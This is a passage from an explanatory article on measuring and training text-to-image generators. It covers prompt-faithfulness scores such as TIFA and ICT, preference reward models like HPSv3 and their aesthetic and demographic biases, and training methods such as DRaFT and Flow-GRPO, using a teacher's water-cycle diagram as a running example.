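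3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision-language model looks at the picture and answers the remaining questions.

The score is the share of the $N$ questions for which the answer from the picture, $A_i^{\text{VQA}}$, matches the expected answer, $A_i$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[A_i^{\text{VQA}} = A_i\big]$$

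If all six questions survive the third step, a photo of two dogs fails both questions about the number and scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Hu and colleagues compared TIFA with human ratings of 800 pictures from five generators. TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. The comparison may favour TIFA a little, because the annotators were told to base their ratings on how many elements were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts.

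The model that answers questions about the picture also makes mistakes. The best one tested in the TIFA paper agreed with people on 84.5 per cent of questions. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a flawless picture with six questions would get full marks only about 36 per cent of the time. Better models have since appeared, and anyone using TIFA can use one of them instead.

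A better model wouldn't fix the weighting, however. Every question counts equally, so if a prompt for a diagram has 20 elements and only the arrow's direction is wrong, the score is still about 0.95.

### Counting objects and reading labels

An object detector is a program that finds objects in a picture and names them. Given the prompt "three dogs and a red car", a test can use one to count the dogs, look for the car and check its colour. This takes less guesswork than using a general question-answering model, but Hu and colleagues note that such tests cover only objects, numbers, colours and positions, leaving out activities, materials, weather and much else that people ask for. A detector also recognises only the kinds of object it has learned, which are unlikely to include a hand-drawn evaporation arrow.

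A common check for text inside a picture uses a program to read the letters, then counts the single-letter changes needed to turn them into the requested words. If a label should read "evaporation" but the picture has "evaporaton", one of 11 letters is missing, so the score is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91. Lee and colleagues used a separate reward for text rendering when they trained Krea 2. But a spelling check doesn't test whether a label is in the right place, so a correctly spelled "evaporation" would pass even beside the arrow for rain.

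### Checklists

Lee and colleagues also used a checklist reward. They broke each prompt into requirements that a judge model could check against the picture. The judge was a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The elements in TIFA have at most three words, whereas a checklist item can state a whole relation, such as "the evaporation arrow runs from the sea up to the cloud". Lee and colleagues chose checklists over an overall rating so that the reward for following the prompt wouldn't turn into a reward for general image quality.

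Judge models miss faults that people see at once. General-purpose judges often missed distorted text and the malformed hands and limbs that Krea's training could produce, so Lee and colleagues trained a separate model to detect these faults. Developers also combine checklists with preference rewards, partly because a short prompt provides little to check. A checklist for "a hedgehog" has one item, which almost any picture of a hedgehog satisfies.

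### The words, the meaning and the need

All of these methods start from the words of the prompt. Those words, what the user meant by them, and what she needs are three different things.

Suppose the teacher asks for a water-cycle diagram with the sun, the sea, a cloud, rain, a river and an arrow labelled "evaporation". A program turns this into a checklist of six items. She also meant the arrow to point upwards, but that seemed too obvious to mention. And she needs her pupils to learn that water evaporates from puddles and soil, though she may not have considered that the picture had to show this.

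| Diagram | Checklist | As she meant it? | Do the pupils learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six items, with the arrow pointing down from the cloud | 6 out of 6 | No | No |
| All six items, with the arrow rising from the sea | 6 out of 6 | Yes | No |
| A puddle in place of the river, with arrows rising from the sea, the soil and the puddle | 5 out of 6 | Mostly | Yes |

The third diagram would teach her class the most, but it scores lowest. Even a perfect judge model would give it the lowest score, because it lacks the river she asked for.

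A more careful prompt can state more of what the teacher means. If she specifies the arrow's direction, the checklist will include it. Covering what her pupils need is harder, because she would have to know in advance where they were likely to go wrong. A developer could also tell the judge model the diagram's purpose and ask it to write its own checks, such as whether a child might conclude that only the sea gives off vapour. But the judge's answer would be a prediction about children, and the teacher would still have to test the diagram with some.

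### When extra detail lowers the score

The third diagram lost a point because it left something out. With CLIP, a picture can also lose points for what it adds. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, explain this in terms of information. Let $I(t)$ be the information in the prompt, $I(v;t)$ the part of it that the picture shows, and $I(v|t)$ whatever else the picture contains. They approximate CLIP's cosine as

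$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\big)}}$$

They propose measuring only how much of the prompt the picture contains, $I(v;t)/I(t)$. They call this the ICT score, for "image-contained text". If a prompt contains 10 units of information, the two formulas give:

| Picture | Prompt information shown | Extra information | CLIP | ICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, with a fifth of the request missing | 8 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
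| Complete, with nothing added | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete and full of detail | 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By the CLIP formula, the sparse picture beats the detailed one even though it leaves out part of the request.

The formula is a rough model of CLIP, whose real cosines are mostly near 0.3, but Ba and colleagues found the same tendency in practice. They took 800 short prompts, had a language model add detail to each, and ran both versions on six generators. For all six, the pictures made from the detailed prompts scored lower on CLIP and on BLIP, another network that matches pictures with text. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the BLIP score from 0.831 to 0.757. The detailed pictures also scored lower on ImageReward and PickScore, two preference reward models built on BLIP and CLIP.

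The drop in scores probably has little to do with the language model changing what the prompts asked for, though such changes would justify lower scores. Experts checked 1,000 examples from a larger set that Ba and colleagues made in a similar way, and found that 95 per cent of the pictures met the requirements.

It is less certain that the detailed pictures were better. Ba and colleagues cite higher aesthetic scores, but these came from the LAION predictor, which has strong biases.

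### Training the ICT score

To build a scorer that doesn't penalise detail, Ba and colleagues started with 360,000 prompts for which people had already chosen between two pictures. For each prompt, they added a third picture, generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from a more detailed version of the prompt. They trained CLIP to predict a target score for every picture. The target for the third picture was 1. For the picture people had chosen, it was the original CLIP similarity divided by a threshold, with a maximum of 1. The rejected picture's target was calculated the same way but capped at the chosen picture's target.

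They tested how often each scorer ranked a pair of pictures in the expected order:

| Scorer | Pairs that people voted on | Third picture against people's choice | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64% | 53% | 60% |
| PickScore | 75% | 75% | 79% |
| ICT | 65% | 100% | 88% |

(The average also includes pairs of the third picture and the rejected one.)

ICT has by far the best average, but nobody voted on the third pictures. Ba and colleagues assumed these were the best and trained ICT to rank them first. On the pairs that people did vote on, ICT did about as well as the original CLIP and scored ten points below PickScore. The third pictures also all came from a single recent generator, so a scorer could rank them first just by recognising that generator's style.

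The user study is better evidence. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo against their scores and asked ten annotators to compare pictures for 300 prompts. The version trained with ICT beat the original 56 per cent of the time. A version trained with a companion score, based on the picture alone, won 71 per cent of the time, and one trained with the product of the two scores won 67 per cent. Most of the improvement that people noticed therefore seems to have come from making the pictures more attractive.

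ICT was at least much safer to train on than CLIP. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training with ICT raised the generator's GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.71, while training directly on CLIP made the generator collapse and lowered its score to 0.13.

Whether a scorer should tolerate extra detail depends on what the picture is for. Someone who asks for a fantasy castle will probably like ivy and storm clouds. In a diagram for ten-year-olds, decoration makes the arrows harder to follow, but a perfect ICT score would still give a cluttered diagram full marks. A teacher could ask for a simple diagram, and Ba and colleagues show examples of their trained model following such requests, including one for a single green triangle.

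### Long captions and short prompts

Ba and colleagues added detail to their prompts because generators tend to draw richer pictures from long descriptions, a result of the captions used in training. For Krea 2, a program first reads any text in the picture. A captioning model then uses this text and facts such as camera settings and the names of people or places to write a long description. Finally, a cheaper language model rewrites the description in several lengths and formats. Lee and colleagues included short captions but trained mostly on long ones, because these give the network more to learn from in each picture, which speeds up training.

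Long captions mention nearly everything in a picture, so a generator trained on them may learn that anything a caption leaves out is probably absent. It could then treat a five-word prompt as the caption of a very plain picture, or fill the gaps with whatever was most common in training. Either way, the missing details affect the picture, though the user may have left them out only because they were in a hurry.

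Users also write in many forms. Lee and colleagues found ordinary sentences, tags, instructions, Markdown and even detailed computer code in their users' prompts.

An agreement score barely measures this problem. A shorter prompt has fewer details to check, so a dull picture from a five-word prompt can easily get full marks.

### How Krea trained its prompt expander

Krea's answer is its prompt rewriter, which it calls a prompt expander. Lee and colleagues trained it in two stages.

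In the first stage, the expander learned to imitate captions, much as the Qwen team's rewriter did. A language model shortened long captions into casual prompts like those a user might type, and the expander's developers trained an open-source language model to reconstruct the originals. The examples also included a chain of reasoning about what the user probably wanted, which improved the results. The developers gave extra weight to artistic pictures and biased the expander slightly towards photographic descriptions when a prompt seemed to call for a photograph.

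An expander trained this way writes captions that resemble the originals, but such captions don't necessarily lead to good pictures. The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning. The expander wrote several expansions of each prompt, the generator drew a picture from each, and training favoured the expansions that earned the highest rewards. Some rewards measured the quality and appeal of the picture, while others checked whether the expanded text was faithful to the original request. The team also checked for unsafe content and for additions the user clearly hadn't asked for, and used these two checks to gate the whole reward, so an attractive picture couldn't make up for failing one.

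The choice of prompts also mattered. Lee and colleagues mixed realistic requests with known failures, some taken from bug reports and from images that people inside the company had rated poorly. They looked for prompts that were "hard but not hopeless", because if every expansion of a prompt does equally well or equally badly, training has no basis for favouring one.

The expander also tended to settle on one safe style that earned high rewards for almost any prompt. To prevent this, the team added a reward for variety, using another network to measure how much the pictures in each group differed. When they tried phasing out this reward during training, the pictures quickly became less varied once its weight was too small, so they kept it to the end.

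For the teacher, a varied set of diagrams is useful if one of them includes the puddle, but a measure of visual difference may score four colour schemes with the same missing arrows just as highly. The faithfulness checks have a similar limit. They can detect a departure from what she wrote, but not a wrong guess about what she left out, which a clarifying question could catch. If she types "water cycle diagram" and the expander adds snowy mountains and vapour rising from the sea, nothing in the longer prompt contradicts hers.

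Krea trained its expander much more carefully than the GPT-4 rewriter that canceled over half of the gain from upgrading to DALL-E 3, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often the expanded prompts match what users had in mind.

Some newer tools reduce the need for words. Krea's latest model, Krea 3, edits existing pictures, and a user can draw a box and describe what should change inside it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a generator that also accepts boxes showing where each element should go. The teacher could draw a box around a reversed arrow and ask for it to point up. Boxes also make agreement easier to check, because a program can compare the picture outside the box before and after the edit.

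### What agreement scores are good for

The best argument for agreement scores is that a stated request gives people something definite to judge. When Hu and colleagues asked annotators how well pictures matched their prompts, agreement between annotators was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. It rose to 0.88 for specific questions about what a picture showed. In the studies by Otani and Dutta, where annotators rated realism and suitability for a purpose, agreement never exceeded 0.45. The studies used different pictures and questions, but the gap is large.

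Checking requirements one at a time also shows developers what to fix. Hu and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion models of the time handled colours and materials well but had trouble with shapes, counting and spatial relations, which a single overall score would not have shown.

Generators have improved a great deal on such tests. Ba and colleagues give these GenEval results:

| Model | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Position |
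|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (2024) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The 2024 model counted much better than DALL-E 3 but was worse at putting objects in the right place, so models with similar overall scores can have quite different abilities.

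Current models can handle much harder prompts than earlier ones could. In 2023, Hu and colleagues found that agreement dropped quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals or foods, and they listed text inside pictures among generators' weaknesses. By 2026, Lee and colleagues described dense text and precise prompt-following as established abilities of the best generators. GPT Image 2 can include most of the requested elements even in research illustrations, which usually have many parts. It does less well on the relations between those elements, so agreement scores can still reveal faults in a leading model.

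Agreement scores are most useful for rejecting pictures. If the teacher asks for a labelled arrow and the picture has none, she probably can't use it, whatever its other merits. A developer should still look at some of the rejected pictures, in case one is still useful, like the diagram with a puddle where the river should be. Agreement scores don't help developers choose among pictures that pass every check, so they usually turn to scores based on what people prefer.

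## Scoring images by learned human preference

When several pictures all contain what the prompt asked for, people can still say which one they like best. They can't vote on every picture a generator makes during training, so developers collect a large set of votes and use them to train a preference reward model, which predicts how people would vote on other pictures.

### From votes to a score

An annotator sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks one. The reward model, a neural network, takes the prompt $c$ and a picture $x$ and returns a single number, $r$. Most developers link these numbers to votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a voter will choose picture 1 over picture 2:

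$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two water-cycle diagrams score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of voters will choose the first. It predicts 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 95 per cent if the first diagram leads by 3 points.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_l - r_h}\big)$$

where $r_h$ is the score of the picture the voter chose and $r_l$ the score of the one she rejected. For the two diagrams, a vote for the first gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for the second gives 1.31, so a surprising vote changes the network more. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that several earlier image reward models minimise this same loss, although their papers write it in different ways.

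The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every score for one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the votes give no firm basis for comparing scores across prompts, such as a diagram's with a portrait's.

A picture's lead also reflects how many people prefer it, not how strongly. If 95 per cent of voters like a picture of a glowing valley slightly better than a plain diagram, the valley leads by 3 points. A teacher who can't use the valley picture at all gets one vote, the same as someone who barely noticed a difference.

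### Who votes, and on what

Three widely used reward models appeared in 2023, each trained on its own collection of votes. HPSv3 followed in 2025, trained on a larger collection called HPDv3.

| Reward model | Who voted | Prompts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators | Real users' prompts | 137,000 |
| PickScore | Visitors to a web app | The visitors' own | 584,000 |
| HPSv2 | Annotators | Users' prompts and photo captions, edited by a language model | 798,000 |
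| HPSv3 | Annotators and some Midjourney users | Users' prompts and descriptions of photographs | 1.17 million |

The voters for the three older models had different instructions, which Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues summarise in *Bias at the End of the Score*. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures overall. PickScore's voters typed a prompt and chose the result they preferred. HPSv2's annotators considered both the match to the prompt and image quality, but quality took precedence.

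For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities and "choose the one you prefer". They told annotators not to consider only how well the picture matched the text. Before starting, each annotator had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs judged by a panel of 20 professional artists. Between 9 and 19 people then voted on each pair in the main collection, and the researchers trained only on pairs where confidence in the verdict reached 95 per cent.

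These precautions remove careless voters, but they can also remove people with unusual taste, since somebody who consistently prefers rough sketches to finished paintings might fail the entrance test. Average agreement among annotators was 76.5 per cent, up from 59.9 per cent for HPSv2's collection. Ma and colleagues present this as a sign of better data, though part of the increase may come from choosing annotators who already agreed with the artists.

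HPSv3 predicts the human choice in 76.9 per cent of test pairs from its own dataset, 85.4 per cent of those from HPSv2's and 66.8 per cent of those from ImageReward's. Guessing would get 50 per cent. A reward model can't reach 100 per cent when the voters disagree.

Some developers now train reward models for their own generators. For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an open vision-language model on automatically generated pairs and human votes. The voters all worked in house and knew the generator's strengths and quirks, so they could watch for faults that outsiders might miss, but they were a much narrower group than the public.

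### What a vote leaves out

Most annotators don't need the pictures they judge, and they judge them quickly. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, people took about 6 seconds on average in one and 10 in the other, and the fastest answer took less than a second. In 6 to 10 seconds, a person can notice an ugly colour or a malformed hand but can hardly follow every arrow in a diagram of the water cycle.

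Giving annotators more time wouldn't solve the whole problem, because they still wouldn't know that the diagram is for ten-year-olds who think puddles vanish. Ma and colleagues warn that their data may be a poor guide to scientific diagrams. They chose the mixture of subjects to match common requests, which include far more characters and landscapes than diagrams.

Votes from users on their own prompts are better evidence, because the users know what they had in mind. Midjourney, an image generator popular with artists, shows four pictures for each prompt, and the user's choice among them can serve as a vote. These choices and votes from PickScore's web app make up about a third of the pairs used to train HPSv3. But users still vote before they have used the picture, as visitors to an arena do.

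### Two tastes and one score

*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. Either user's votes would be enough to train a model that serves that person well. But according to the paper, merging the two sets of votes produces a preference too weak in either direction to please anyone.

Suppose half the voters are fashion fans and half are minimalists, and they compare a fashion photograph, a minimalist drawing and a polished compromise between the two. In each group, 80 per cent choose their favourite style over the compromise, but 95 per cent choose the compromise over the other group's style.

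| Choice | Fashion fans | Minimalists | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise over photograph | 20% | 95% | 57.5% |
| Compromise over drawing | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Photograph over drawing | 99% | 1% | 50% |

The Bradley-Terry formula fits the last column exactly if the photograph and the drawing both score 0 and the compromise scores 0.30. A program that picks the highest score would always pick the compromise, even though 80 per cent of the people in each group would rather have something else. The compromise scores highest because people choose it over the opposite style more reliably than they choose their own style over it.

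The result changes if one group is much larger. When 70 per cent are fashion fans, the photograph beats the compromise by 57.5 per cent to 42.5, and the minimalists get the picture they like least.

The score already predicts the overall result perfectly, so more votes wouldn't help. The missing information is which group each voter belongs to. The confidence filter for HPSv3's annotated pairs would also discard most comparisons this evenly split, so the model would learn mainly from pairs both groups agreed on.

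HPSv3 predicts a spread as well as an average score for each picture to allow for uncertain labels, so its predictions are less confident when votes are divided. But a single bell curve can't show whether a wide spread means that everyone was unsure or that two groups were sure of opposite answers.

### A default for users who state no style

The compromise may still be a sensible choice for a user about whom the developer knows nothing. Fitting the formula to each group separately, with the compromise at 0, puts the group's own style at 1.4 and the opposite style at −2.9. A user equally likely to belong to either group would get an average of −0.8 from the photograph or the drawing, and 0 from the compromise. (This treats the scores as measures of value to each user, which votes alone can't establish.)

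Much of what voters agree on also has little to do with taste. Few people want a portrait with six fingers on one hand or a landscape with smeared trees. A reward model that learns to reject such faults helps both groups.

In the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticize averaged preference but grant that a generator may reasonably follow general preferences by default. They object when those preferences override a style the user has explicitly requested.

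### When the user asks for something else

Guo and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask for conventionally unattractive pictures. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 captions of everyday photographs to include effects such as darkness, muddy colour, blur or an awkward composition. The effects came from the "bad" ends of 12 scales that annotators use to rate images. Each generator then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite.

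In one example, the rewritten prompt asked for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, evoking loneliness and anxiety. HPSv3 scored two pictures against this prompt, giving 14.56 to the clear one made from the ordinary caption and 11.89 to the gloomy one the prompt described. By the simple Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.67 points means that about 94 per cent of raters would prefer the clear picture.

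Across the test, HPSv3 preferred the requested picture only 38 per cent of the time. The older models did better, and the results show a pattern when set beside the voters described by Ma and colleagues:

| Reward model | Main source of votes | Preferred the requested picture |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users | 85% |
| HPS (HPSv2's predecessor) | Users | 84% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76% |
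| MPS (2024) | Annotators | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) | Annotators | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators | 38% |

Both models trained on users' own choices scored higher than all four trained mainly on annotators' choices. HPSv2's annotators put image quality ahead of matching the prompt, and HPSv3's were told to consider more than the prompt, so these two models' low scores may partly reflect the annotators' instructions. The six models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't confirm this. But the result suggests that a preference model doesn't have to ignore the prompt, especially if it learns from the choices of the people who wrote the prompts.

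CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on preferences, chose the requested picture 91 and 97 per cent of the time respectively, so the prompts weren't too difficult to understand. However, a judge model supplied the correct answers for this test, and the prompts are deliberately extreme. The 38 per cent figure applies to cases where beauty conflicts with the request, and doesn't measure how often HPSv3 fails on ordinary prompts.

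Famous paintings also got low scores. Guo and colleagues had a language model write a factual caption for each one, then gave HPSv3 the caption and the painting. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15.

These numbers are striking but are weaker evidence than the paired test. The paintings and the AI images had different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. Reward models' training data also contains few old paintings. A fairer test would use a single prompt for an anxious expressionist figure and check whether HPSv3 scores Munch's version or a glossy one higher.

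Guo and colleagues came closer to this with faces. They generated a happy face, then used Google's Nano Banana to edit it to look sad, angry or afraid while leaving everything else alone. In one example the happy face scored 14.60, the sad one 12.80, the angry one 11.40 and the fearful one 10.60. They repeated the test on a larger set, using prompts that asked for the negative emotion:

| Model | Chose anger when asked | Chose fear when asked | Chose sadness when asked |
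|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 picked the happy face 81 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for anger. The happy face was always the original and the others were edits, so small flaws from editing may have lowered their scores. Starting from an angry face and editing it to look happy would show how much this matters.

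Some generators had the same bias. DanceFlux is Flux Dev trained further with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards. A judge model picked which of each generator's two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. It picked the attempt at the unattractive picture 56 per cent of the time for Flux Dev, but only 36 per cent for DanceFlux. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the rate went from 71 to 69 per cent after training on PickScore, which is too small a change to count as evidence of harm.

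Nano Banana succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Its pictures from the ordinary captions averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, well within the polished range, so it did not succeed by making all its pictures unattractive. A generator can evidently produce attractive images by default and still produce something different when a user asks for it.

### Who appears when the prompt doesn't say

A default also fills in details the user may not have thought about. A clinic that asks for "a photo of a doctor" does not specify the doctor's race, sex or clothing, and a score meant to measure quality can influence all three.

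Abdel Magid and colleagues studied this with three generators that draw a picture in a single step, adjusting only the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. They first found noise that produced, for example, a Black doctor from a prompt that didn't mention race. They then gradually raised the score and used software to classify the person in the final picture. As a control, they adjusted the noise to increase fine detail, without a reward model.

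The table shows how many people of each starting group the software classified as White at the end.

| What the search raised | Black at the start | Asian at the start | Latino at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| Fine detail (control) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% |

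The classification is imperfect. It compares each face with photographs of people who reported their own race, and even the control changed the label for a third of the Latino faces. But HPSv2 and ImageReward changed labels so much more often than the control that labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly all the people who started as White stayed White under both HPSv2 and ImageReward.

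Preference training doesn't always have this effect. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from versions of CLIP, yet HPSv2 changed far more faces than CLIP did, and PickScore changed fewer than CLIP. The pictures and votes collected for training seem to matter a great deal, although the study doesn't separate their influence from other training differences.

When the prompts named a person's sex, raising the PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some pictures showed people with less clothing or in a sexualised pose, though no one had requested either. PickScore's votes came from anonymous visitors who used their own prompts, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in the collection. The data is a plausible cause, but Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test this.

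Researchers compared scores for sets of pictures that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or sex. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". For prompts naming an occupation, the gap between scores for pictures of men and women tended to follow each sex's share of that occupation in US employment statistics. If a hospital used these scores to choose posters for recruiting male nurses, pictures of men might score lower than pictures of women.

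The study doesn't cover HPSv3, and training a generator with several rewards may give different results. Still, a user who doesn't specify a person's appearance hasn't asked for the one a reward model scores highest. Developers can check whether a score changes who appears in the pictures by comparing pictures from before and after they select or train with it.

### Krea's case for an opinionated model

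Krea responded to the averaging problem by building a model around its team's taste instead of trying to please everyone. It made the model, FLUX.1 Krea, with Black Forest Labs to avoid the "AI look". Black Forest Labs calls the model "opinionated" and promises users pleasant surprises.

In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Krea produced the requested unattractive picture 78 per cent of the time, the best result in the Flux family. A model with a strong house taste can evidently still follow instructions. But Krea was built from a less processed version of Flux than DanceFlux was, which may account for some of its advantage.

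A model trained toward one taste suits people who share it. In the example with two groups, a developer could serve the fashion fans very well by training only on their votes, but the minimalists would have to use another model. That works if other companies offer models for other tastes and users can find them. It does little for someone who needs both fashion pictures and line drawings, and training on a taste in photography doesn't help a teacher get the arrows right in her images.

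Krea's work still involves averaged votes. Black Forest Labs cites human preference tests in which the model matched the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. Lee and colleagues call general aesthetic rewards "inherently subjective", but still used one to train Krea 2.

Krea 2 also lets users specify their own taste. They can supply one or more pictures as style references, set how strongly each applies, and mix them. A separate setting controls how freely the model interprets the prompt, and at the most literal setting the model draws only what the user described. There are also sliders for intensity, complexity and movement, each from −100 to 100.

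Guo and colleagues recommend letting users decide how strongly general preferences affect their pictures, and these controls come close to this. A minimalist can supply three drawings she likes and immediately get results in that style. But she needs to have suitable examples or know which slider to move.

### Personal reward models

A developer can also learn each user's taste from her choices. One simple design keeps the shared score and adds a correction for user $u$:

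$$r_u(x,c) = r(x,c) + w_u \cdot \phi(x)$$

- $r(x,c)$ is the score that everyone shares.
- $\phi(x)$ is a short list of numbers describing the picture's style, such as how plain or colourful it is.
- $w_u$ is a list of weights for this user, fitted to her votes with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

In the example with two groups, the compromise leads the drawing by only 0.30, so a minimalist's correction has to raise the drawing's score relative to the compromise by more than that. The shared part still penalises six-fingered hands, so she doesn't have to teach the model about them.

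Researchers have tried several forms of personalisation. Guo and colleagues cite Jin and Chua, who proposed giving each user a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's behaviour. They also mention LAPIS, a collection of artwork ratings that records how much people differ as well as the average rating. Guo and colleagues criticise this line of work for leaving out deliberately rough or degraded pictures, where a shared score fails most clearly.

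A personal model needs votes from its user. Suppose it only has to learn whether she prefers plain or decorated diagrams, and she picks the plain one 73 per cent of the time when the two are otherwise alike. The majority of her choices will match her preference 88 per cent of the time after 5 comparisons, and 97 per cent after 15. Fifteen clicks is a small effort for a designer who makes pictures every day, but more than most people would accept for a single birthday card. If her preferences for colour, layout and level of detail are also uncertain, the model needs more votes, or pairs chosen carefully enough to test several preferences at once.

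Until she has voted, she gets the shared score and its biases. The company also has to store a record of her choices, which may reveal things about her other than which diagrams she prefers.

One person's taste can also vary with an image's purpose. Dutta and colleagues found that annotators judged pictures differently for T-shirts and phone backgrounds. If a teacher uses one account for wall posters and worksheets, the model could average her preferences for bold posters and plain worksheets into a style that suits neither. She could label each request with its purpose, and the model could keep separate weights for each purpose, but every new purpose would then need its own votes.

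Her votes also can't teach the model about something she doesn't notice, such as a missing arrow over a puddle.

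## Training against a score and detecting reward hacking

A developer can use a preference reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several finished pictures, or to train the generator to score higher. Training changes every picture the generator makes afterwards. There are two main ways to do it. One calculates how each of the generator's parameters affects the score and adjusts them all to raise it. The other generates a group of pictures and reinforces the ones that score best.

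### Passing the gradient back through the generator

A reward model is a neural network, so a computer can work out how its score would change if any pixel changed slightly. The generator is a neural network too, so the computer can also work out how each pixel would change if any parameter did. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, combine the two calculations in a method called DRaFT. Let $G_\theta(\epsilon, c)$ be the picture that a generator with parameters $\theta$ makes from noise $\epsilon$ and prompt $c$. Training tries to maximise the average score

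$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\epsilon}\big[\,r(G_\theta(\epsilon,c),\,c)\,\big]$$

by repeatedly making a picture and moving the parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises its score fastest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, r(G_\theta(\epsilon,c),\,c)$$

Suppose that raising one parameter by 0.1 brightens one pixel by 0.05, and that this brightening raises the score by 0.1. Raising the parameter by 0.1 then raises the score by about 0.1, so training increases the parameter. Computing the gradient $\nabla_\theta r$ does this calculation for every parameter at once, adding up each parameter's effects through all the pixels.

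Clark and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which took 50 steps to make an image. Passing the gradient back through all 50 takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can grow out of control. They got the best results for the computing power used by passing the gradient back through only the last step. This still affects the whole image, because the network uses the same parameters at every step. Their methods raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method did.

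The gradient points towards anything that raises the score, whether or not a person would notice or like it. In Clark and colleagues' test on animal prompts, the pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical.

### Reinforcing the best of a group

Some scores have no useful gradient. For example, a program that counts the dogs in an image gives the same answer until a whole dog appears or disappears, so the count doesn't show which pixels to change. Reinforcement learning can still train on such a score because it needs only the score's value.

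Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made this work for diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, is the one that DRaFT outpaced. At each step the generator has a noisy picture $x_t$ and chooses a slightly cleaner one, $x_{t-\Delta}$, with some probability. The score arrives only when the picture is finished, and training follows the gradient

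$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

The sum points in the direction that makes the steps behind this picture more likely, and the score sets the size of the update. In this plain form, even a poor picture becomes more likely if its score is above zero.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, instead compare each picture with others made from the same prompt. If a group of $G$ pictures has scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of picture $i$ is

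$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four pictures that score 2, 4, 4 and 6 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that produced the last picture more likely and those that produced the first less likely. But scores of 2.00, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.04 give the same advantages. When the pictures are about equally good, the small differences between their scores may be mostly error, and the formula gives that error as much weight as a real difference in quality.

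Flow-matching models normally make no random choices after the starting noise, so their steps have no probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding fresh noise at each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. They also limit how far one round of training can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a step under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. Training maximises the average of

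$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\big)$$

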